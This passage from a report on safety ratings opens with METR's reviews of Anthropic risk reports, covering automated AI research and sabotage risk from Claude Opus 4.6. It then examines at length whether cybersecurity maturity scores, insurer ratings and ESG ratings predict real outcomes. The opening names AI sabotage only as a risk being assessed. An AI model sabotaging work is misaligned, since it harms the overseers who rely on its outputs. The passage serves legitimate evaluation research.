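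METR had drawn similar distinctions before. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR reviewed the August report's version of that section in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

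In a March review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted a "very low" rating partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record can rule out frequent major incidents but not rare ones. After ten weeks without one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a week, or about 16 a year, at 95% confidence. The record is also weak evidence about a successor, especially if the earlier model caused no major incident only because it wasn't capable enough.

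## What cybersecurity maturity scores say about breaches

Cyberattacks are much more common than AI catastrophes, and security researchers have scores for thousands of companies and software projects. They can therefore test whether higher scores go with fewer security problems, which nobody can yet do for AI. In some studies, higher scores went with more problems, and researchers have since tried to find out why.

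### How a maturity model assigns a level

The Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), from the US Department of Energy, rates an organisation in ten domains on a scale from level 0 to level 3. One of its practices is the vulnerability assessment, in which an organisation looks for weaknesses in its own systems. The requirements rise with each level:

- **Level 1.** The organisation carries out assessments, even if only on an ad hoc basis.
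- **Level 2.** It repeats them periodically and after certain triggers, such as a change to a system.
- **Level 3.** People independent of the staff who run the systems carry them out.

To reach a level in a domain, an organisation needs all the practices listed for that level and all lower levels. A firm that hires independent assessors but skips one level 2 practice stays at level 1. Organisations usually rate themselves.

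A maturity level is a claim about what an organisation does, not about whether attacks on it fail. Attackers can still breach a firm with level 3 assessments through a flaw that the assessors missed or that nobody fixed in time.

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates similar checks for projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In *OpenSSF Scorecard*, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) describe the tool's 18 checks, each scored from 0 to 10. One check, branch protection, covers settings that restrict changes to a project's main code. It has five tiers, and a project must complete each tier before earning points on the next.

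The total is a weighted average. Items count 10, 7.5, 5 or 2.5 depending on whether the risk is critical, high, medium or low. Suppose a project scores 10 on avoiding dangerous workflows (critical), 3 on branch protection (high), 0 on having a security policy (medium) and 10 on having a licence (low). Over these four items, it gets

(10 × 10 + 7.5 × 3 + 5 × 0 + 2.5 × 10) / 25 = 5.9

If the tool can't reach a conclusion about branch protection, it leaves that item out and the average rises to 7.1.

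Some items are easy to pass. A project passes the security policy item if it contains a file called SECURITY.md. At the time of the study, an empty project got full marks for avoiding dangerous workflows because it had no workflows.

### Higher scores and more reported flaws

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard results with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of reusable JavaScript and Python code.

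The individual items were poor predictors of vulnerability counts. In three statistical models they explained 9% to 12% of the variation, and a fourth model did slightly worse than predicting the average for every package. The total score explained only 4%, and the relationship ran in the wrong direction. Each extra point was associated with half a vulnerability more, and the typical package had about two.

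Scorecard's "Vulnerabilities" item checks whether a project has known, unfixed flaws. Because this overlaps with the outcome, the researchers removed it from the models that used individual items. For the total score, they used Scorecard's own, which includes the item, but none of the packages had an unfixed vulnerability, so the item couldn't have caused differences between their totals. Any overlap would also have weakened the result, since unfixed flaws lower a project's score.

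The choice of packages is a bigger problem. The researchers started with about 958,000 packages and kept roughly one in 400, all of which had at least one reported vulnerability. If good practices prevented a package from ever having a reported vulnerability, the study left that package out. The study also compared different periods, because Scorecard at the time measured practices from the last 90 days of activity, while the vulnerability counts covered each package's whole history.

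People also have to find a flaw before it can appear in a database. The packages had an average of 72 million downloads, and popular software attracts more scrutiny. Zahan and colleagues cite a study in which five detection methods found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system, while the public list of known vulnerabilities contained 11 for that system.

### A larger study with the opposite result

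Zahan and Williams (2025) tried to fix these problems in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*. They studied 146,951 npm projects, including many with no known vulnerabilities, and counted only flaws that were open when they collected the data. The count included flaws in a project's dependencies, the other packages it relies on. They also adjusted for a project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies.

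This time, higher totals went with fewer vulnerabilities. The result held when the researchers matched projects scoring above the median with otherwise similar projects scoring below it. The size of the difference is less clear, because the paper reports 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but its regression uses a logarithmic scale, on which a coefficient of −1.4 would mean about 75% fewer per point.

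The result also suffers from criterion contamination. The vulnerability counts come from Scorecard's "Vulnerabilities" item, which gives 10 points for no open flaws, 9 for one and 0 for ten or more. The total is Scorecard's weighted average, which includes this item. In a typical project with no automated workflows, the item makes up about 13% of the weight:

7.5 / 57.5 = 0.13

Ten open flaws therefore take about 1.3 points off the total, even if they are unrelated to the project's other practices. That is a large drop in a sample where 90% of projects score 3.6 or less.

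The results for individual items are better evidence because the researchers left "Vulnerabilities" out of that analysis. The other 12 items together explained 38% of the variation in vulnerability counts. In matched comparisons, four of the five most informative items were associated with fewer vulnerabilities: active maintenance, branch protection, a licence and dependencies fixed at specific versions. The fifth, code review, was associated with more, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

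A licence file can't prevent a security flaw, so its appearance on this list suggests that the items partly reflect how carefully people run a project in general. Such a sign of care may help a developer choose between two packages, but adding a licence to a badly run project wouldn't make it safer.

Among the 15% of projects with suitable data, those with high scores took about 75 days longer than matched projects to replace dependencies with known flaws once a fix existed. Among larger, newer and more popular projects, though, those with high scores were faster.

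*AgOSS* (2026), a smaller study of agricultural software, found no clear relation between Scorecard totals and the number of vulnerabilities in a project's dependencies. The correlation was 0.23, too weak to be statistically significant with a few dozen projects. Agricultural projects had lower scores than the comparison projects (a median of 3.3 against 5.2), but also fewer vulnerabilities, probably because they had fewer dependencies.

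All three studies count flaws, not breaches. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, cites research finding that only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. So a project with ten obscure flaws may be safer than one with a single flaw that attackers already use.

### Companies that disclose breaches score higher

S&P Global (2026), which sells company ratings to investors, found a similar pattern in scores for how companies manage information security. The scores, which ranged from 0 to 100, covered 11,765 public companies in 62 industries. Companies that had disclosed one or more breaches had the highest average score, followed by those that reported zero breaches and then those that disclosed nothing about breaches. The pattern held in most sectors, with consumer goods and real estate among the exceptions.

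The scoring rules explain part of this, because S&P Global gives zero points for a practice if a company publishes no relevant information about it. Companies that publish little therefore get low scores whatever they do in private. S&P Global acknowledges this possibility and doesn't claim that the practices cause breaches or the reverse.

That rule doesn't explain as easily why companies with breaches score higher than those that reported none, since both groups disclosed something. Companies with better monitoring may detect breaches that others miss, as in the earlier example of firms A and B. A breach may also have raised a company's score by persuading it to improve its security. A researcher who sees only the current score could then conclude that good security leads to attacks.

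Company size is another explanation, because large companies can afford a security department and also have more for criminals to steal. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result. In both size groups, high-maturity companies have a third fewer incidents than low-maturity ones.

| | High maturity | Low maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms with an incident | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
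| Small firms with an incident | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All firms with an incident | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

Across all firms in this example, high maturity goes with more incidents because most high-maturity firms are large, and large firms attract more attackers. Comparing firms of the same size would correct for this. In real data, researchers also need to account for other things that attract attackers, such as valuable data or an industry that criminals often target.

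In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) model security incidents as the result of the threat a firm faces, its exposure and the quality of its security. Researchers can't observe any of these directly, so they need several indicators for each. They show that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, with more compromised systems. Once studies account for threat and exposure, security helps explain which organisations attackers compromise.

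*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that the number of addresses and domains web hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%, about a tenth of what remained. A hosting company can't reduce the number of addresses and domains it manages much without losing business, so a safety score that ignored size would mostly penalise large companies.

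### Precautions before and after an attack

The simplest way to account for investment made after a breach is to check which came first. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, cite two studies of American hospitals that show the difference this makes. One linked security investment with more breaches. The other separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to be breached.

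Gandal and colleagues surveyed 993 Israeli firms on 20 security precautions and on whether the firm had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident. The researchers didn't know when the firms had adopted their precautions.

They tried to separate cause from effect by using a security directive that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017, well before the period the survey covered. All 993 firms knew about the directive, and 384 said they had fully implemented it.

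| | Fully implemented | Partly or not implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of precautions | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Firms with an incident | 42% | 49% |

If the extra precautions are the only reason for the difference in incidents, then

effect of one precaution = (42 − 49) / (15.8 − 14.7) = −6.4 percentage points

Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It uses only the differences in precautions associated with the directive and leaves out the rest, which may be responses to attacks. With the same adjustments for size and other characteristics, the estimate was −4.7 points per precaution.

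Gandal and colleagues assume that the directive matters only through the number of precautions, which is doubtful. They treat implementing it as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents by leading firms to adopt more precautions. But a vigilant firm may also hire better security staff or set up the same precautions more carefully. The estimated benefit of adding precautions would then be too large, because it would include the effects of these other differences. Some firms may also have implemented the directive after an attack, which the researchers think makes their estimate too small.

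The study's most striking result is that, among large firms with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The 95% confidence interval for this 38-point drop is very wide, from an 81-point drop to a 5-point rise. "Incident" also includes attempted attacks, and only about 10% of the firms that had an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the original positive correlation was misleading, but weak evidence about how much harm the precautions prevent.

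### Security ratings and insurance claims

Commercial rating companies can rate a firm's security without asking the firm about its precautions. Bitsight, for example, collects data that outsiders can see, such as out-of-date software, badly configured websites and computers that send spam, and combines it into a rating. A higher rating is meant to indicate better security.

The best evidence for such ratings comes from the insurance industry. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, from October 2022, compared Bitsight's ratings with claims by clients who bought cyber insurance through the firm. It covered about 12,000 organisations from 2018 to 2021, some for several years. The analysts took each organisation's rating at the start of each year and counted the malicious attacks that year that led to a claim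 or notification. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, which implies about 375 incidents.

| Bitsight rating | Risk of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

This is much closer to the study outlined in the previous section than anything done with an AI safety scorecard. The ratings came before the incidents, and the outcome was an event serious enough to involve an insurer. Firms also have a financial reason to report such events to their insurers, even though they may prefer to keep a breach out of the news.

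Bitsight had an interest in the result, since it supplied the ratings and published the study, which advises companies to use Bitsight's data when they negotiate insurance. But it had no access to the claims data, and it says Marsh McLennan chose the method independently. These safeguards make it hard for a rating company to tailor its scores to the outcome, though a company is still less likely to publicise a study in which its ratings fail.

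The published comparison doesn't adjust for an organisation's size or industry. Large organisations have more systems for outsiders to find fault with and for criminals to attack, so size could account for part of the difference between bands. The sample may also understate the risk among the lowest-rated firms. Insurers who use Bitsight's data write more than half of cyber insurance by premium, and if they turn away firms with very poor ratings, those firms won't appear among the clients.

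Four components of the rating predicted claims better than the rating itself. The strongest predictor was how quickly an organisation installs security patches. According to Marsh McLennan, the overall rating gave these components too little weight, and Bitsight planned to use the study to revise its formula. A revised rating would need testing on new claims, because a formula fitted to past incidents will look more accurate on those than on future ones.

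A low rating doesn't mean that a breach is likely in any one year. If the top band had an incident rate of 1.5%, the bottom band's would be 7.2%, and about 93% of organisations in the bottom band would have no claim that year. An insurer with thousands of clients can use that difference to set prices, but it is less useful to a company choosing between two suppliers.

### Scans and questionnaires

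External scans and questionnaires measure different parts of an organisation's security. A scan can find an unpatched web server whatever the organisation says about its patching, but it can't detect staff training, internal monitoring or most backups. A questionnaire can cover all of these, but its accuracy depends on honest and well-informed answers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes the choice as one between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it.

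A yes/no answer can miss how well an organisation uses a precaution such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. But when Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims in 2023, it had the weakest relation to claims of the 11 precautions tested. The review suggests that organisations may apply it inconsistently, for instance by leaving some accounts without it, or that large organisations face attackers who know how to get round it. It concludes that how an organisation implements a precaution seems to matter more than whether it does.

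Maturity models like C2M2 assess at higher levels whether an organisation repeats a practice and has someone independent carry it out. These are better criteria than whether the practice exists, but they still describe a process. How quickly an organisation installs patches is closer to a result, which may be why it predicted breaches so well in the Bitsight study.

Some precautions also predict outcomes they can hardly affect. The review cites a study in which 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom after a ransomware attack, compared with 81% of those without it. A second proof of identity at login doesn't help restore locked files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

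Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Rehearsals could stop a small intrusion from becoming a serious one, but they could also be a habit of firms that take security seriously in general. In either case, an insurer can use a firm's answer about whether it rehearses to set a premium. The explanation matters more to a firm deciding whether to start rehearsing. If many firms began rehearsing only to improve their scores, the answer would become less useful to the insurer too.

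## What ESG ratings show about agreement and prediction

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, and are sold mainly to investors. Marsh McLennan could compare security ratings with insurance claims, but ESG ratings have no single outcome to compare them with. Several agencies rate the same companies, though, so researchers can at least check whether the agencies agree.

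### Six raters and 924 companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared 2014 ratings of 924 companies from six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Every agency's ratings were widely spread. S&P Global's scores, for example, ran from 14 to 94, and Sustainalytics' from 37 to 89. A defender of any of the six could have cited this spread as evidence that its ratings measured something.

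Correlations between pairs of agencies' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was strongest on the environment (0.53 on average) and weakest on governance (0.30). By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Other raters scored some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average.

These correlations are still far from zero. In an earlier version of the study, 15 of the 924 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings and 23 were in the bottom fifth of all six. If the ratings had been unrelated, we would expect about 0.06 companies in each group (924 × 0.2⁶). But each agency put about 184 companies in its top fifth, so an investor who required all six agencies to agree would have had far fewer to choose from.

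### Scope, measurement and weight

Two agencies can rate a company differently for three reasons. They may cover different topics, such as lobbying (scope). They may cover the same topic but score the company differently on it (measurement). Or they may disagree about how much each topic matters (weight). To find out how much each reason contributed, Berg and colleagues did the following:

1. They sorted the agencies' 709 items into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and averaged each agency's items within a category. Items that only one agency used stayed separate.
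2. They estimated each agency's weights with a regression of its ratings on its category scores. The resulting formulas explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the real ratings.
3. For each pair of agencies, they split the difference between the two ratings of every company into three parts.

The parts for agencies A and B are

scope = A's weighted scores in categories only A covers − B's weighted scores in categories only B covers

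measurement = sum over shared categories of common weight × (A's score − B's score)

weight = total difference − scope − measurement

The common weights come from a regression on both agencies' data. The invented example below shows the calculation for one company, with scores in standard deviations above or below the average company. Instead of a regression, the example uses common weights halfway between the two agencies' own.

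| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Labour practices | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | – | – |

A's rating is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B's is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, a difference of 1.0. Then

scope = 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2

measurement = 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.0) + 0.4 × (−0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

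weight = 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3

The last part arises mainly because B gives more weight to labour practices, on which both agencies score the company below average.

A second step combines the results for all companies. Suppose there are three, and the company above is the first.

| Company | Scope | Measurement | Weight | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
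| 3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

Each column adds up to zero, so averages would show nothing. The study instead calculates how much each part contributes to the variance of the total difference:

share = sum of (part × total difference) / sum of (total difference²)

Scope accounts for (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 + 0.4 × 1.0) / 2 = 30%, measurement for 60%, and weight for 10%.

In the real data, measurement accounted for an average of 56% of the difference between raters, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the difference between KLD and MSCI, which bought KLD in 2010 and probably used much of the same data. Measurement accounted for 79% of the difference between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. A share can be negative if one part tends to offset the others, as weight did for most pairs that included MSCI.

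### How much of the disagreement is about facts

The 56% share for measurement depends on how broad the categories are. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Berg and colleagues count that as a difference in measurement, but it could also be called a difference in scope, because the agencies are measuring two different things. If only identical items counted as shared, the agencies would have nothing in common and scope would explain all of the disagreement. With a different set of 26 categories, the share for measurement rose to 60%. Under an alternative method based on regression, scope was as important as measurement. The role of weight remained small in each of these checks, so getting agencies to agree on weights would do little to make their ratings more similar.

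Some of the disagreement does concern facts. Public records should show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, but scores for this correlated at only 0.59. Scores for membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate pact, correlated at 0.92. The lobbying scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated.

An earlier comparison by Aaron Chatterji and others, published in 2016, also covered six raters and found little agreement. Differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the raters' explicit definitions of social responsibility. They concluded that the ratings had low validity. Berg and colleagues point out that this comparison used only a small subset of the items behind the ratings, so it couldn't show how much each cause contributed to the disagreement.

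When ratings of the same construct have low agreement, at least some of them measure it poorly, but the low agreement doesn't show which. One of the six agencies could be accurate and the other five wrong. High agreement can also mislead, as with the two AI company indices that relied on public documents.

### The rater effect

An agency that scores a company highly on one topic, such as water, will probably also score it highly on others, such as labour practices. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, the same halo effect that may have produced the nearly identical scores in the bank's comparison of AI platforms.

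If a company gets good scores in every category because it is well run, all six agencies should score it highly. But suppose the agencies on average give a company 60 for water and 50 for labour practices, and one agency gives it 70 and 60. The extra ten points in both categories suggest that this agency has a better opinion of the company as a whole.

Berg and colleagues measured the effect using the categories that all six agencies covered. The company being rated explained 22% of the variation in scores. Company and agency together explained 38%, an increase of 16 percentage points. The increase was 15 points when the analysis also allowed for companies being better in some categories than others.

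Some of that increase is automatic, because a regression with thousands of extra terms will fit some random noise. If no scores were missing from the ten shared categories, the standard correction would reduce the rater effect to roughly 10–13% of the variation, which is still large for something that shouldn't affect the scores at all.

The study doesn't establish the cause. Agencies may assign analysts to companies instead of categories, so that one person's opinion of a company influences all its scores. Another possibility, which came up in discussions with S&P Global, is that some raters won't give a company a good score on an item if it left the matching question in their questionnaire unanswered, whatever it does in practice. A company that ignores the questionnaire would then score badly in many categories.

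Averaging more categories doesn't remove a halo. If an agency's good opinion of a company adds ten points to every score, the average of 50 categories is still ten points too high. But random errors tend to cancel out, which may be why the agencies agreed more on the environment overall (0.53) than on water (0.36) or energy (0.38).

### Different questions for different investors

The agencies can reply that they never promised to measure the same thing. One investor may care most about emissions and another about the treatment of workers, and having several ratings serves both. Berg and colleagues accept this argument for differences in scope and weight, which they regard as matters of legitimate opinion. In a short summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check them against, as credit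 ratings do with defaults.

This argument defends an agency that publishes its topics and weights well, much as the formative reading defended AI company indices. It doesn't help when two agencies give opposite answers about the same company's lobbying. It also makes the phrase "a high ESG rating" nearly meaningless unless the speaker names the agency.

### Signal in the noise

Noisy ratings can still contain information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) ask whether ESG scores contain any signal and answer yes, especially about the relationship between scores and stock returns. Their evidence comes from Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, which treats each rating as a noisy measure and uses the other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise. In the simplest case, with two ratings, the correction is

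corrected effect = covariance of returns with rating 2 / covariance of rating 1 with rating 2

Noise in rating 1 makes an ordinary regression underestimate the effect, as Spearman's formula predicts. The corrected regression removes this bias if the noise is unrelated to rating 2 and to returns. The correction raised the estimated effects by a median factor of 2.1. That is about what we would expect from the low agreement between agencies, since two equally good ratings that correlate at 0.54 would need a correction factor of 1/0.54, or about 1.9.

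The ratings therefore have something in common that is related to returns. The correction can't identify what that is, because it removes only the errors that the agencies don't share. If every agency gives higher scores to companies that publish more information, the effect of publishing stays in the "signal". Returns are also a poor test of conduct, because investors who buy highly rated companies' shares could push up the price even if those companies pollute as much as others.

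### KLD's strengths and concerns

Pollution and legal violations are much closer to what an environmental rating should predict. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007) used them to test the KLD ratings, which most academic studies of ESG had relied on. KLD recorded "strengths", such as efforts to prevent pollution, separately from "concerns", such as trouble with regulators.

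The concerns summarized a company's past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths did not accurately predict either outcome.

Past failures seem to be better evidence of future failures than good intentions are. A refinery that polluted heavily last year will probably do so again this year, so the concerns could predict pollution even if KLD's judgement added nothing to the company's record. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD wasn't making the best use of publicly available data, so an investor could probably have made better forecasts from the same information.

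The result for strengths could hide a real benefit from good practices, because companies in dirty industries have the most reason to adopt pollution programmes. The same can happen in cybersecurity.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can make a score less predictive. Many studies calculated a single KLD rating by subtracting a company's concerns from its strengths. Suppose concerns correlate at 0.30 with later violations, while strengths vary as much as concerns but are uncorrelated with concerns or violations. The combined rating then correlates with violations at only −0.30/√2, or about −0.21 (negative because a higher rating should mean fewer violations). An AI index that averages companies' incident records with their published policies could lose information in the same way, so reporting the two separately would help readers.

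KLD's ratings did better on diversity and governance. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that these ratings summarised past performance and also predicted future performance. Past performance did not fully explain their predictive power, so they may also have picked up differences in the quality of management. KLD may have done better on these subjects because a rater can observe who sits on a board more easily than it can predict how much a factory will pollute. An agency's ratings can therefore have some criterion validity for one outcome and very little for another.

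### Disclosure and company size

Larger companies tend to get higher ESG ratings. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) showed this using the ratings that Refinitiv now sells. Scores also rose with a company's resources for providing ESG data and with the amount of data available about it. The paper questions whether the ratings favour big companies that can afford to report more.

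The figures in the six-agency study fit this pattern. Refinitiv's average score was 50.9 for all 4,013 companies it rated, but 73.5 for the 924 that all six agencies covered. Companies that attract six raters are probably larger and better documented than most. They may also behave better, since a large company can afford more environmental and safety staff, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to paperwork. S&P Global's information-security scores had the same problem.

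Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, perhaps because they had more material to interpret differently. If a company publishes nothing, several agencies may give it the same low score, so high agreement can be a sign of missing evidence. Berg and colleagues still recommend standardising what companies disclose, so that agencies at least start from reliable data.

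### How companies respond to their ratings

Even a rough rating can change what companies do. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred companies, using KLD's decision to rate many more companies than before. Companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The improvement was concentrated in highly regulated industries and among companies with cheap ways to improve.

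This is better evidence for the value of pressure than Meta's decision to answer the AI Safety Index's survey, because the researchers looked at companies' emissions, not their paperwork. The result also depended on KLD criticising companies with real problems, which it seems to have identified fairly well in its concerns.

Disagreement between raters weakens this pressure. A company that improves its score with one agency may see no change at another, which gives it less reason to spend money on improvements. Berg and colleagues also warn that chief executives whose pay depends on a rating may aim for that agency's targets and neglect other problems. Making every agency use the same rating would give companies a single target, but Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose this. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make manipulation easier, and discourage research into better measures.

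### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) leaves ESG rating agencies free to disagree but regulates how they work. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies and can fine them.

- **Methods.** They must be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification", and agencies must review them at least once a year. Agencies must also keep records for five years that would allow someone to replicate a rating.
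- **Disclosure.** Agencies must publish their methods, data sources and limitations, and say whether and how the methods rest on scientific evidence. They should rate environmental, social and governance conduct separately, or publish the weights if they combine them.
- **Conflicts of interest.** A rating agency may not sell consulting, credit ratings or auditing from the same legal entity. It can offer some other financial services if it keeps them separate. Analysts may not help rate a company whose shares they own, except through diversified funds.

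Rated companies also get at least two working days to point out factual errors before their first rating appears, but they may not influence the method or the result.

These rules would prevent some of the problems described in this section and the one on rubric authors. An investor could check whether a rating covers lobbying, for instance, and a company couldn't buy advice on its rating from the agency that issues it. But the regulation doesn't require an agency to show that its ratings predict conduct or agree with anyone else's. It bars ESMA and other authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods, and it requires agencies to state that their ratings are their own opinion.

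The EU's 2009 regulation on credit rating agencies, which served as a model for parts of the newer ESG regulation, requires agencies to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing. In effect, it requires criterion validity, which is feasible because everyone agrees on what a default is. An ESG method only has to be "capable of justification", and an agency could meet that requirement with a reasoned argument for its choice of items.

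The regulation has applied since July 2, 2026. On July 28, the European Commission published detailed rules on disclosure and on separating ratings from other business (A&O Shearman, *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*, 2026). They apply retroactively from July 2 (Linklaters, *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*).

Existing agencies had until November 2 to apply for authorisation. Small ones could instead notify ESMA by that date that they wanted to use a lighter temporary regime. ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) shows that several small agencies, including Germany's Creditreform Rating and Italy's Ecomate, had registered under that regime by August 13. An agency that applied on time can keep operating until ESMA decides.

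Investors could easily misread the public register. ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) explains that the register temporarily includes agencies that have only announced their intention to continue, so a listing doesn't always mean that ESMA has approved an agency's procedures. Even full authorisation wouldn't mean that ESMA had tested the ratings. The Commission has until January 2, 2029, to assess whether the regulation, including its ban on interfering with methods, has improved the quality and reliability of ratings.
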